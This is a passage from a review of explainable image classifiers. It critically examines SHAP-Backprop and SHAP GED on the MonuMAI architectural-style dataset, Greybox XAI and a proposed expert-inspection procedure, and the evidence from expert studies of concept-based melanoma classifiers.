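The weight increases the penalty for the detector's errors, but it doesn't directly penalise the classifier that uses the detected parts. This helps if the detector caused the problem, for example by mistaking a rounded arch for a trefoil arch. The extra weight then pushes it harder towards the annotators' label, and the false evidence for Renaissance may disappear. But if the facade really has a trefoil arch, the same weight trains the detector to recognise that arch with more confidence. This would raise the arch's total, and the classifier might rely on it even more. Díaz-Rodríguez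 and colleagues acknowledge that misattribution can have several causes, including recurring detection errors. They mention penalising the classifier as well, but did not try it.

The second stage can still change indirectly, because the procedure retrains it after every pass of the detector through the training photographs. Normally the second stage starts training only after the detector has finished. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues say the extra training time was not a big issue in practice.

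SHAP-Backprop also ignores absent parts, since a part without a box has no box error to multiply. For the facade above, absent parts contribute 0.34 of the 0.38 gained by Renaissance, and SHAP-Backprop cannot penalise any of it. Some of those contributions reflect good reasoning, such as the one from the lack of a broken pediment. But if the classifier had learned to favour Renaissance whenever a facade has no triangular pediment, SHAP-Backprop could not penalise that.

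### Results on MonuMAI and PASCAL-Part

Without SHAP-Backprop, the average SHAP GED on a test set of 219 MonuMAI photographs was 0.93, or just under one difference from the expert graph per photograph. One weighting reduced the average to 0.55, a fall of about 41%, while another raised it to 1.16, an increase of about 25%.

On PASCAL-Part, SHAP-Backprop had little effect on agreement or made it worse. These results are weak evidence for or against the procedure, because the dataset's graph uses the same word for the legs of people and sheep, and Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues distrust the score there.

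The spread on MonuMAI is hard to explain from the formulas alone. For contradictions as small as the trefoil arch's, all four weightings multiply the loss by nearly the same number, so they should train nearly the same detector. Larger contradictions on other facades may account for the difference. It could also be chance, because a neural network learns something different from each random starting point. Training each version several times would show how much the score varies under the same weighting.

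*Bridging the Gap* (2024), a survey of methods that combine neural networks with symbolic knowledge, gives a more favourable account. It reports that the linear whole-photograph weighting improves interpretability "while maintaining good classification performance", but leaves out the weighting that made agreement worse. The survey also cites EXPLANet's lead over ResNet-101 as evidence that expert knowledge improves performance. But the architecture does not need the expert graph to make predictions, so this lead is evidence for the value of labelled parts, not of the graph.

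A classifier can also have a perfect SHAP GED and poor accuracy. If a classifier ignores the photograph and always answers "Baroque", no part ever changes its scores, so every contribution is zero and the attribution graph is empty. The projection of the expert graph is then empty too, so the distance between them is zero, although the classifier is right only about a third of the time. The classifier that adds up the experts' links would also have almost no wrong edges, although it misclassified almost half of the test photographs. A low SHAP GED therefore means little without the accuracy, and the same applies to the distance of zero that Bennetot and colleagues later reported for their Greybox classifier.

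### The size and reliability of contributions

SHAP GED depends only on the sign of each contribution. The trefoil arch on the example facade adds 0.04 to the Renaissance score, but it would produce the same wrong edge if it added 0.40. A contribution of 0.40 would be a serious flaw because one Gothic arch could decide the answer, whereas 0.04 hardly affects it.

Unlike SHAP GED, the misattribution function takes the size of a contribution into account, so training reduces a different quantity from the one the score measures. If training cuts a wrong contribution from 0.40 to 0.01, the misattribution nearly disappears but SHAP GED stays the same. If another contribution moves from 0.001 to −0.001, SHAP GED counts a whole edge as lost although the classifier has barely changed. Averaging the misattribution over the test set would better measure how much the classifier relies on evidence that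 the experts reject.

*Knowledge Graphs and Explainable AI as Complementary Resources for Urban Mining* (2026) describes a way to preserve importance values when moving from an explanation to a graph. Urban mining is the recovery of materials from existing buildings and products, and the paper's examples include door parts such as the leaf and the seal. The method matches each important region of an image to an item in the knowledge graph. It then adds up the importance of smaller components to get values for the larger ones that contain them, and uses these values to weight the resulting statements about the object. If the graph has no item for an important region, that region's importance remains unassigned. Recording unassigned importance could be useful for MonuMAI, because EXPLANet can assign importance only to the fourteen kinds of part on its list, and its explanations don't show how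 much evidence it misses from other parts, such as a buttress or a rose window.

Using only the sign also makes the score sensitive to errors in the Shapley values, which Kernel SHAP estimates from a sample of the possible groups of parts. The example facade may contain such an error. The four style scores are probabilities, so if they add up to 1, each part's contributions to them must add up to zero. The published contributions of the rounded arches are +0.03 for Baroque and zero for the other three styles, which add up to 0.03. Rounding to two decimal places could explain only up to 0.02 of this. An error of 0.01 would be harmless in a chart, but it can create or remove an edge, because the algorithm draws one for any contribution above zero.

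A test on a different kind of network suggests that such errors can be common. *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (2026) compares SHAP with a logic-based explanation method on networks whose units exchange all-or-nothing signals. The researchers counted an input as relevant if the size of its SHAP score exceeded a fixed threshold. On average, 47% of the inputs counted as relevant had no working connection to the hidden layer, so they could not have affected the output and their exact Shapley values would be zero. The false positives therefore probably came from estimating the values with too few samples.

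The problem is easier to avoid in EXPLANet's second stage, which has only fourteen inputs, so a computer could run it on every possible group of parts instead of a sample. The algorithm could also require a minimum contribution, such as 0.02, before it adds an edge. On the facade above, the trefoil arch's edge would pass that threshold, but a threshold of 0.05 would remove it and leave no wrong edges. Anyone reporting SHAP GED with a threshold would have to show how the score changes with the threshold.

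In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) object to using Shapley values to explain models, even when the values are calculated exactly. They regard SHAP as a prime example of a method that lacks rigour and can mislead people. They favour symbolic methods, which derive each input's importance from a logical description of the model. If they are right, a wrong edge in the attribution graph may come from the explanation method, even when the classifier's reasoning agrees with the experts.

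### Evidence from outside the part

The attribution graph also doesn't show which parts of the image the detector used. An edge between the trefoil arch and Renaissance means that the detector's output for the arch affected the Renaissance score. The detector may have recognised the arch partly from the tracery around it, or from the general look of the facade.

In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) measured this kind of leakage in classifiers based on Vision Transformers. These networks divide an image into small patches and repeatedly exchange information between them. After a few rounds, the data stored for a bird's wing also contains information about its head and the background. The classifiers they tested explain their answers by crediting regions of the image, such as a part, or an area that resembles a typical example of a class.

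Their main test gives the network only the patches from one of these regions at a time. On CUB-200, a standard collection of bird photographs, accuracy fell by 33 percentage points for the two least affected classifiers and by 82 points for the most affected. Retraining the last layers under the same restriction recovered only part of the loss. A network can be inaccurate on isolated regions because it was never trained on them, so the results after retraining are stronger evidence that the classifiers needed information from the rest of the image.

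Tomczyk and colleagues also tested the explanations directly, by changing the pixels. For each region $r$, they compared the evidence credited to it in the full image, $F_r$, with the evidence credited to it after they had removed all the other regions, $A_r$:

$$C = \frac{\sum_r |A_r - F_r|}{\sum_r |F_r|}$$

If the evidence for a wing comes only from the wing, removing the head changes none of it, so the result is zero. For a typical existing method, between 8% and 52% of the evidence changed. The reverse test painted over a part with the image's average colour and measured how much evidence the classifier still credited to it. The existing models kept 75–95% of that evidence in the examples shown.

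These figures don't apply directly to EXPLANet, because its detectors are of a different type. But Faster R-CNN also processes the whole photograph before it scores individual boxes, so its confidence in a part can depend on pixels outside the box. The same tests would work on MonuMAI. A researcher could paint over everything except the trefoil arch and check whether the model still detects it, then paint over only the arch and check whether the detection disappears.

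Tomczyk and colleagues built a classifier, IsoPartFormer, to avoid leakage. It processes each part separately and lets two parts exchange information only in a separate step for that pair. The score of a class is the exact sum of the contributions from the parts and the pairs, so there is no need to estimate Shapley values. With six parts, there are at most 15 pairs. The contributions predicted the effect of removing a part with a rank correlation of 0.94, compared with at most 0.34 for competing methods. The classifier was also more accurate than the average of the existing explainable models across 11 datasets.

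IsoPartFormer's pairs could represent a rule such as "these two parts indicate Baroque only when they occur together", which neither the MonuMAI graph nor SHAP GED can express. However, the system discovers its parts without using labels, so they have no names. An expert would have to examine and name the parts before anyone could compare the system's contributions with an expert graph, and some parts might not match any term art historians use.

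### Using one graph for training and testing

The fall in SHAP GED from 0.93 to 0.55 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because training and evaluation used the same 17 links. It shows that training can bring the classifier closer to the graph, but not that the graph is right or that the classifier now reasons better about buildings. If flat arches really are common on Renaissance facades, a classifier that stops using them will get a better score but may become less accurate.

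SHAP-Backprop is a form of explanation-guided learning. These methods usually train a model to minimise the sum of two losses, one for wrong predictions and one for explanations that differ from a human's. *Where Not to Learn* (2026) uses a loss of this kind but treats the human input as weak guidance that may be incomplete, whereas SHAP-Backprop treats each of the 39 links that the experts left out as a definite "no". *Where Not to Learn* also warns that overlap between a model's explanation and the human's does not establish that the model relies on the features they share.

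In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested whether such training changes what a model does or only how its explanations look. They placed small pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and trained two networks to recognise the clothing. They also added misleading cues that often matched the correct answer: a coloured square in the corner, a particular type of background, or a tint over the whole image. In the most extreme version, the cue matched the type of clothing in 95% of the training pictures. Because they built the images themselves, they knew which pixels belonged to the clothing and which to the cue.

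Two of the training methods constrained the explanation. One penalised any importance assigned to pixels outside the clothing, and the other pushed the explanation to match the clothing's outline. Two others changed the training pictures. One added pictures with everything but the clothing removed, and the other discouraged confident answers when the clothing was missing.

The methods that worked on the explanation had the clearest effect on expert agreement, measured here as the share of importance that fell within the outline of the clothing. They raised this share by up to 14 percentage points on average. But they improved average accuracy by at most 1.6 points on test pictures in which the researchers had broken the connection between cue and answer. Training on pictures that showed only the clothing improved this accuracy by up to 4.8 points and also made the network rely more on the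 clothing. This method worked best for the coloured square and for strongly misleading backgrounds. It helped less with the tint, because the tint covers the clothing and remains when the clothing is cut out.

Dembinsky and colleagues chose the strength of each method by its accuracy on the same kind of test picture they used to report the gains, so even these modest improvements may be somewhat overstated. They also found that neither better agreement nor better accuracy reliably made the explanations more faithful. Ranking the methods by agreement alone would have wrongly put those that mainly improved the explanations ahead of the one that most changed the model's behaviour.

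The comparison with SHAP-Backprop is not exact. A network that processes raw pixels has many ways to produce a neat explanation while relying on something else. EXPLANet's second stage has much less room to do this because it receives only fourteen numbers, and SHAP-Backprop never adjusts the explanation directly. However, the detector does process raw pixels, and Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues' score does not measure how the detector arrives at its list of parts. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) identifies a related problem in scores that compare a heatmap with a box drawn by a person. These scores do not separate expert agreement from faithfulness, and an explanation can match the box perfectly even when the model relies on something outside it.

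Other work on explanation-guided training reports mixed results. *SHAP-Guided Regularization in Machine Learning Models* (2025) adds SHAP values to the training loss of models for tabular data, and reports more stable explanations with strong predictive performance. The paper describes this work as a first exploration. For images, *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) reports that existing explanation-guided methods did not achieve higher test accuracy than ordinary training. It suggests that one cause is a conflict between the explanation loss and the prediction loss. A change that improves the explanation may worsen the prediction, and training can get stuck. SHAP-Backprop avoids this conflict because it multiplies the detector's loss instead of adding a second one, but it also influences the classifier's reasons less directly.

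*Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) favours keeping expert rules as part of the working model. Users can then see how the rules and the detected parts led to an answer, and can correct a part to see how the answer changes. SHAP-Backprop instead uses the graph only during training. A museum using the finished classifier would not find the experts' links in it, and would need to calculate the attribution graph again to check whether a new prediction followed them.

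SHAP GED would be a more independent test if researchers hid some of the links during training. Setting an expert entry to zero in the misattribution formula removes its penalty, so they could train with 12 of the 17 links and measure agreement on the other five. If agreement also improved on the hidden links, the classifier would have learned something more general than the entries it was penalised for breaking. With so few links, the result would depend heavily on which five they hid, so they would need to repeat the test with many different selections. A second group of art historians could also write their own graph without seeing the first, which would show whether the trained classifier agrees with experts in general or only with the team whose graph was used to train it.

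## Expert inspection of single predictions

No one has to look at the photograph to calculate SHAP GED. If the detector wrongly detects a trefoil arch on the facade and the classifier treats it as evidence for Gothic, the resulting edge matches the expert graph and the score does not get worse. An art historian looking at the photograph can see that there is no such arch. Bennetot and colleagues suggest this kind of human check for Greybox XAI, their two-stage classifier, after finding a case in which the expert graph cannot determine the style.

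### How Greybox classifies a facade

Greybox detects parts with DeepLabv3+, a segmentation network that assigns every pixel of a photograph to one kind of part or to the background. MonuMAI has boxes around its parts but no exact outlines, so Bennetot and colleagues trained the network to fill in the boxes. As a result, the coloured areas on its maps are roughly rectangular. Where two boxes overlapped in the training data, the shared pixels went to the smaller one, so that a large part would not cover the small parts inside it.

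The next step turns the coloured map into a list of ones and zeros, with a one for each kind of part detected with a confidence above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.50, a rounded arch with a confidence of 0.51 has the same effect on the predicted style as one with 0.99, and a row of ten arches has the same effect as a single arch. (EXPLANet instead adds up the confidences, so a doubtful arch counts for less than a clear one.) Bennetot and colleagues point out that one pixel of a part also has the same effect as 3,000, so a wrongly labelled speck can add a part to the list if its confidence is high enough.

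The second stage is a logistic regression with one weight for every pair of a part and a style. It calculates the probability of style $k$ as

$$P(k) = \frac{\exp\bigl(\sum_j w_{k,j}\, z_j\bigr)}{\sum_{c} \exp\bigl(\sum_j w_{c,j}\, z_j\bigr)}$$

Here $z_j$ is 1 if part $j$ is on the list and 0 otherwise, $w_{k,j}$ is the weight of that part for style $k$, and $c$ runs over all four styles. Each part on the list adds its weight for a style to that style's score. The exponential function makes the scores positive, and the division makes the four probabilities add to 1.

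Bennetot and colleagues trained the two stages separately, the regression on the parts the experts had marked and the network on the photographs, and then joined them without further training. The network is trained to label pixels correctly, not to produce the right list of parts. Blurred edges around ten large arches can therefore increase the training loss more than missing one small pediment, although only the missed pediment would change the list.

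For each photograph, the finished system produces a sentence that names the style, the detected parts and their weights. It can also colour in the parts or black out everything else. The blacked-out version may not show all the pixels used in the classification, although Bennetot and colleagues describe it that way. DeepLabv3+ processes the whole photograph, so pixels in the blacked-out area may have helped it recognise the parts.

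### Accuracy from annotations and from images

When Bennetot and colleagues gave the regression the parts marked by the experts, it predicted the right style for 97.65% of facades. Naive Bayes, a simple method that treats every part as a separate piece of evidence, reached only 94.32%. With the segmentation network's list of parts, the regression's accuracy was 94.04%. If these figures come from the same test photographs, the regression's error rate rises from 2.35% with the experts' list to 5.96% with the network's list, so detection mistakes account for about three-fifths of the errors made with the network's list.

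Classifying images through named parts lowers accuracy slightly. Bennetot and colleagues trained a version of DeepLabv3+ to predict the style directly, and it was right 96.02% of the time. ResNet-101 scored 95.69%, and DeiT-B, an image transformer, scored 96.48%. On PASCAL-Part, Greybox reached 88.30%, about two points below the same three networks.

Bennetot and colleagues also describe Greybox as far more accurate than EXPLANet, for which they give 90.40% on MonuMAI. This comparison is not like for like, because the EXPLANet experiments used the smaller version of the dataset, with one fewer kind of part. ResNet-101 appears in both sets of experiments and makes the difference visible:

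| Classifier | EXPLANet experiments | Greybox experiments |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 84.9% | 95.69% |
| EXPLANet (RetinaNet detector) | 90.4% | 90.40% |
| Greybox | – | 94.04% |
| Sum of the experts' links | 54.79% | 54.79% |

The ResNet-101 figure rose by nearly 11 points, but the figures for EXPLANet and the sum of the experts' links are the same in both columns. The Greybox paper almost certainly took those two from the earlier experiments. EXPLANet was 5.5 points ahead of the ResNet-101 trained alongside it, and Greybox was 1.65 points behind its own. EXPLANet may have come out ahead only because the earlier ResNet-101 had fewer photographs or poorer training. Finding out which design is more accurate would require training both on the same photographs.

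### A graph edit distance of zero

To compare Greybox with the experts, Bennetot and colleagues drew an attribution graph from the regression's weights, linking a part to a style wherever the weight was above 0. Their expert knowledge graph has 18 links, the 17 that EXPLANet's developers used plus one between Gothic and pinnacles. The graph edit distance between the two graphs was zero. They conclude that the explanations are the same as those of art historians and are "globally valid", provided the segmentation is correct.

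Greybox's distance of zero can't be compared directly with EXPLANet's average of 0.93 or 0.55, because SHAP GED compares a new graph for every photograph, while Greybox has a single graph for the whole classifier. Fifteen parts and four styles make 60 pairs. A distance of zero means that all 18 pairs linked by the experts have positive weights and the other 42 do not. The regression learned these weights from the marked parts, so the experts' links do describe the general pattern in the dataset.

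The result may also help explain why EXPLANet counted the flat arch towards Renaissance, contrary to the experts' graph. Because the distance is zero, the flat arch cannot have a positive weight for Renaissance in the Greybox regression, which learned from the experts' own marks. This makes it somewhat more likely that EXPLANet's detector was confusing flat arches with lintelled doorways, although the different photographs could also explain the discrepancy.

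However, the zero is weak evidence that Greybox reasons like an art historian, because the comparison, like SHAP GED, depends only on signs. The experts link six parts to Renaissance. The regression gives four of them (rounded arches, lintelled doorways, portholes and triangular pediments) a weight of 0.04 or less for that style, but each of these weak links still counts as a full match.

The dividing line at 0 is also partly a convention. In the formula above, adding the same number to a part's weight for all four styles changes all four scores equally, so every probability stays the same. For example, subtracting 0.02 from each of the four weights for rounded arches would lower the Baroque weight from 0.13 to 0.11 and the Renaissance weight from 0.01 to −0.01. Greybox would classify every photograph as before, but the link between rounded arches and Renaissance would disappear, and the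 distance would be one instead of zero. Common training settings avoid this ambiguity by making each part's weights average zero. A positive weight then means only that the part favours a style more than it favours the average style.

The distance also contains no information about the detector, because the graph comes from the regression alone. If the same regression were attached to a detector that names parts at random, the distance would still be zero. Much of the argument therefore depends on the segmentation being correct, and someone has to check that photograph by photograph.

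### Baroque or Renaissance

Even a correct segmentation may not be enough to identify the style. The experts link rounded arches, lintelled doorways and portholes to both Baroque and Renaissance, and Bennetot and colleagues consider the case where the detector finds only these three. The table shows the published weights, with totals and differences added.

| Part | Weight for Baroque | Weight for Renaissance | Difference |
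|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded arch | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Lintelled doorway | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Porthole | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Total | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.24 |

The ratio of the two probabilities is $e^{0.24}$, or about 1.27, which is a split of 56 to 44 in favour of Baroque. The actual probabilities are lower because Gothic and Hispanic-Muslim also take a share, but this does not affect the ratio. Greybox would label the facade Baroque and cite three parts, all of which the experts link to Baroque, although according to the same graph the facade could just as well be Renaissance.

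Like the published formula, the calculation leaves out the intercept, the fixed starting score that a logistic regression usually gives each class. But the regression probably needs one to reach 97.65% accuracy. Without it, a facade with a rounded arch, a lintelled doorway and a triangular pediment would always score higher for Baroque than for Renaissance. These are the three most common kinds of part in the 1,092-photograph version of the dataset, so the combination is unlikely to be rare on Renaissance buildings. About a fifth of the photographs in the public release show Renaissance facades, and misclassifying even one in eight of them would push the error rate above 2.35%.

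The fitted regression therefore probably gives Renaissance a higher starting score, which parts typical of other styles then lower. The published weights are consistent with this. Bennetot and colleagues note that the largest positive weight for Renaissance is only 0.14, for the serliana, whereas a Solomonic column has a weight of −0.36. If Renaissance starts more than 0.24 above Baroque, the facade with the three shared parts would be classified as Renaissance after all. The explanation would still list only the three parts and their weights, so a reader would not learn that the prediction was due to the starting score.

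Comparing graphs cannot show whether the answer is right, whichever style ranks first. This case led Bennetot and colleagues to suggest that people inspect such predictions.

### A procedure for checking one prediction

They make their suggestion in a single, loosely worded sentence. They want the evaluator to verify that the detected parts with the highest probabilities correspond to the "top-most probable detected components" in the image. Read literally, this compares the detector's ranking with itself. More usefully, it could mean checking that the parts in which the detector has most confidence are really in the photograph, or that they are also the parts that matter most to the predicted style. Both checks are worth making. According to the rest of the sentence, which is clearer, the evaluator should also check whether the image contains some other part that would by itself determine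 the class.

Put in order, the checks make a procedure that an art historian could follow:

1. Rank the detected parts by detection confidence.
2. Rank them again by contribution, meaning how much each part favours the predicted style over the runner-up.
3. Compare the two lists.
4. Check that each named part is in the photograph.
5. Look for a part that the detector missed and that would settle the style.

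The first ranking would need support from the software. Greybox discards the confidences once it has made its list of ones and zeros, and a segmentation network produces a confidence for each pixel rather than each part. Greybox's developers would need to save these values and choose how to summarise them for each part, such as by averaging over each coloured area.

For the second ranking, the difference between a part's weights for two styles is a better guide than its weight for the predicted style alone. A porthole has a larger weight for Baroque than a lintelled doorway (0.10 against 0.07), but its weight for Renaissance is also larger, so both parts shift the choice between the two styles by 0.06. Using differences also avoids the problem of the arbitrary zero, because adding the same number to all of a part's weights does not change the differences between them.

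The lists can rank parts differently without there being an error, because a part's confidence has no influence on the style once the part has passed the threshold. The historian can use the differences to decide where to look first. A part with a large contribution and low confidence deserves the closest inspection, since the answer may depend on a doubtful detection. A part with high confidence and hardly any contribution, such as a clearly visible triangular pediment, is probably in the photograph but does little to explain the prediction.

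Suppose Greybox labels a facade Baroque after finding a rounded arch with a confidence of 0.97, a lintelled doorway with 0.93 and a porthole with 0.58. The arch is at the top of both lists, but the porthole most needs checking. If it turns out to be a rose window, the historian can strike it from the list, but the published weights still favour Baroque by 0.18 without it. Each of the three parts favours Baroque even when it is the only one on the list, so confirming or rejecting them one at a time cannot change the answer to Renaissance.

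Searching for a missed part therefore matters most on this facade. Any of the five kinds of part that distinguish the two styles would help, such as a broken pediment or a serliana. Evidence that the graph leaves out would also help, such as the order of the columns or a date carved over the door.

A part that is enough for a historian to identify the style may not determine the classifier's prediction. The historian can check this by adding the missed part to the list and running the regression again. Bennetot and colleagues designed Greybox to allow this. Users can find out which class the system would have predicted if it had detected a different part by changing a zero to a one, or the reverse, in the formula.

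Suppose the detector overlooked a triangular pediment. None of the pediment's weights exceeds 0.03 in absolute value, so adding it can reduce Baroque's lead from 0.24 to no less than 0.18, a split of about 54 to 46. Adding a serliana raises the Renaissance score from 0.06 to 0.20, still below Baroque's 0.30. Renaissance would win only if the serliana also had a weight below −0.10 for Baroque. (An intercept would shift all these margins by a fixed amount.) If the style does not change after the correction, the problem is in the regression, and a better detector would not solve it. Without the recalculation, the historian would naturally blame the missed pediment.

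### Applying the procedure to the reported failures

Bennetot and colleagues describe three ways the segmentation can go wrong, each with an example facade. In the mildest, the segmentation is incomplete but the prediction is correct. In their example, the map misses five occurrences of one kind of part but includes others of the same kind. The list of ones and zeros is the same as with a perfect map, so the predicted style and the sentence of explanation are also the same.

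A historian would notice the gaps as soon as the coloured map appeared over the photograph. Someone who sees five unmarked arches may conclude that the classifier ignored them and reject an accurate explanation. In the last step of the procedure, the historian should therefore look for missing kinds of part, not missing examples of a kind already on the list. The gaps do make the confidence of the remaining detections more important, because the entry depends on them alone. Bennetot and colleagues add that missing an occurrence would be serious in a task where every one matters. An inventory of a building's windows would be such a task.

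When the segmentation is wrong but the prediction is correct, a whole kind of part is missing from the list. On one Gothic facade, for example, the network found two kinds of part and missed a third, but those two were enough for the regression to predict "Gothic". Every statement in the explanation could be true, and every part it names could be in the photograph, so the historian would find nothing wrong until they searched for missed parts.

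Bennetot and colleagues acknowledge that only an expert can judge whether such an explanation is complete. The overlooked part might be a minor detail or the feature a historian would mention first. They suggest looking up the overlooked part's weight to see how important it should have been, but the weight measures importance to the regression, not to art history. The two can differ widely, as with the triangular pediment. Recording the historian's view before revealing the weights would help.

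People also have less reason to keep looking when the predicted style is correct. If a museum asks its experts to inspect only the predictions that seem wrong, they will never see this kind of failure. Missing the part did not make the prediction wrong for this facade, but the same weakness in the detector could do so for a building with fewer clues.

The most serious failure occurs when both the segmentation and the prediction are wrong. On the example facade, the network marked several kinds of part that the annotators had not, and it missed some of the real ones. Bennetot and colleagues write that this misleads the user with an invalid explanation. Someone who reads the explanation without looking at the facade could still accept it, because the regression's links match the experts'.

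The historian should catch this error when checking the named parts against the photograph, unless the false part closely resembles a real one. A pinnacle is easy to tell from a bare roofline, but a slightly pointed arch may be hard to tell from a rounded one in a photograph taken from below. After removing the false parts and adding the missed ones, the historian can run the regression again. If it now gives the right style, the detector's mistakes caused the misclassification. Otherwise, the regression itself has a problem.

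The detector can also add a false part and still get the style right, a failure that these three types do not cover. For example, the network might report the one rounded arch on a Gothic facade as pointed. The answer is correct and agrees with the graph, but the pointed arch it cites does not exist. A historian who checks the named parts would notice this error, which a count of wrong predictions would not include.

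A classifier can also mislabel a facade when it lists the parts perfectly. The regression misclassified 2.35% of facades when it worked from the experts' own marks. On such a facade, the historian will find that every named part is in the photograph and that the list omits no visible part of the fifteen kinds. The mistake must lie in how the regression weighs the parts, or in something the fifteen kinds leave out. The discarded positions and sizes could matter too, for example if a Gothic doorway survives in the corner of a facade that a later architect rebuilt. On a building of mixed style, the historian may disagree with the label.

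Even a careful historian cannot tell from the photograph whether the detector recognised a part by its appearance or by its surroundings. Finding out requires experiments on the image, like those of Tomczyk and colleagues.

The coloured map can also mislead the historian, because each pixel has only one colour. If the annotators drew one box around a whole serliana and another around its central arch, the network would learn to colour the middle as a rounded arch and only the rest as a serliana. A historian might take this for a detection error unless they also checked the list, which would include both parts.

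### Trials with experts

Bennetot and colleagues propose human evaluation but do not report testing it. They themselves compared the network's maps with the experts' marks to identify the three failure types, and no art historian assessed the explanations in their experiments. They mention the System Causability Scale, which measures how well an explanation helps an expert understand causes, only in their review of earlier work.

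A brief search found no later trial of this check. The search did not cover Bennetot's thesis (2022), *A Neural-Symbolic learning framework to produce interpretable predictions for image classification*, or the papers that cite Greybox (the Scopus database lists 35). A trial may therefore exist, but the published sources reviewed here contain no evidence that the procedure works when art historians use it.

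Most tests of related systems have used non-experts. Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The classifiers they studied compare regions of an image with typical examples learned in training. Non-experts can judge whether such a comparison makes sense to them, but checking for a missed serliana requires someone who can recognize one.

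The most closely related study with experts is about birds. *When a Relation Tells More Than a Concept* (2024) presents CoReX, a method that explains an image classifier through concepts and the relations between them. Experts in ornithology and birding ranked its explanations by how useful they were for telling two species apart, and considered whether they emphasised the relevant attributes and helped them understand the classification. The researchers prepared the material with two experts from a Bavarian conservation association and a graduate biologist, all with more than 20 years of experience, and translated it into German, the experts' native language.

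A ranking shows which explanation the experts prefer, but one will come first even if all of them are poor. A high rank is not evidence that an explanation is faithful. In the Greybox check, by contrast, the historian looks for specific errors in a prediction, such as a part that is not there, and can be right or wrong about each one.

*Less is More* (2024) argues that ornithologists should assess the explanations of a bird classifier that performs at expert level, but it uses an identification guide from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology instead of live inspection. The researchers followed the guide to mark two to four distinguishing features of each test species on the photographs, because the existing labels for parts and their shapes were not enough to separate very similar species. They could then compare many explanation methods against the same marks.

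A similar guide could help art historians search for missed parts on facades. For each pair of styles, they could list the features that distinguish the two, including features the detector cannot recognize. This would make the search more consistent from one historian to the next. Someone would still have to inspect each photograph for these features and decide whether the guide applies to an unusual building.

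To test the Greybox check, researchers would have to select enough examples of each kind of failure and mix them with sound predictions, without telling the historians which were which. At 94.04% accuracy, a random sample of 100 facade photographs would contain only about six wrong predictions, and perhaps none caused by a false part. The dataset's existing marks could serve as the answer key if the historians in the trial were not the people who had made them.

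The main results would be the share of false and missed parts that the historians found, and how often they rejected a sound explanation. Several historians should inspect each facade to show whether the check depends on who carries it out. A second group of historians should see only the photograph and the predicted style. If they found just as many wrong predictions, the explanation would have added nothing to what historians can detect from their own knowledge of architecture.

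## Studies with domain experts in medicine and plant science

Nobody knows how well the Greybox check would work for art historians, but doctors have tested similar explanations in their own field. Skin diagnosis is the closest parallel, because dermatologists describe a lesion (an area of abnormal skin) by its named features, much as historians describe a facade by its arches and pediments. The systematic review *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* covers 26 papers on explanations in tools for skin cancer. Seventeen used images such as heatmaps, and only eight used text based on concepts familiar to dermatologists.

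Early studies often measured only whether people liked the explanations. In *Explainable Deep Image Classifiers for Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (2021), Metta, Beretta and colleagues explained each diagnosis with artificial pictures of matching and contrasting lesions. They surveyed experts, beginners and people without training, and reported that the explanations increased trust in the system. But people can also trust a wrong explanation, and later researchers also measured whether the stated reasons matched doctors' reasons and whether the explanations improved diagnosis.

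### A classifier that names features of melanoma

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) measured all of these with 116 clinicians. Their classifier distinguishes melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from nevi, harmless moles that can look very similar.

Its explanations draw on a list of 18 features. Ten indicate melanoma, such as grey patterns or black dots near the edge of the lesion, and eight indicate a nevus, such as a single pattern in a single colour. A panel of board-certified dermatologists approved the list. Fourteen board-certified dermatologists from several countries then used it to annotate 3,611 magnified photographs of 1,981 lesions, all with a diagnosis confirmed by biopsy. The annotators knew the diagnosis, chose the features that justified it and marked where they saw them. One dermatologist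 annotated every photograph and the others covered 200 to 300 lesions each, so each lesion had at least two annotators. The researchers kept every feature that any annotator had chosen.

Like Greybox, the classifier has two stages. A neural network predicts which features are present, and a fixed rule then diagnoses melanoma if the network finds at least two melanoma features. Dermatologists use a similar rule in a common checklist. On a test set of 100 melanomas and 100 nevi, the classifier had a balanced accuracy of 81%, which is the average of its accuracies on melanomas and on nevi. The same type of network reached 80% when it learned the diagnosis directly, without the annotations, so explaining the diagnosis through named features did not measurably reduce accuracy.

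The rule also makes it easy to see which features produced a diagnosis of melanoma. Explanations for nevi are harder to justify. The rule counts only melanoma features, so the classifier labels a lesion a nevus when it finds fewer than two of them. A dermatologist would accept a lesion's single colour as a reason for diagnosing a nevus, but it cannot have caused the classifier's answer.

### Overlap with clinicians' reasons

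In the first phase of the study, the clinicians diagnosed photographs without help, chose features from the list to explain their answers, and marked them on the lesion. Chanda and colleagues compared these choices with the classifier's using the Dice coefficient:

$$D = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the two sets of features, and $|A \cap B|$ is the number of features they share. If a clinician names three features and the classifier's explanation includes two, with one in common, the coefficient is 2/5, or 0.40. The coefficient is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with no features in common.

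The average overlap was 0.27 between the classifier and a clinician, and 0.28 between two clinicians looking at the same photograph. The classifier therefore agrees with clinicians about as little as they agree with one another, which is a more accurate description than strong alignment, the term Chanda and colleagues use. The median for pairs of clinicians was close to zero, so about half of the pairs had almost no reasons in common.

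Some of the low overlap arises because the classifier and the clinician sometimes made different diagnoses, and the list has separate features for melanoma and nevi. Their overlap averaged 0.46 when both diagnosed melanoma, but only 0.23 when both diagnosed a nevus. These cases make up 871 of the 1,089 comparisons, and the overall average of 0.27 implies that the overlap in the rest was close to zero.

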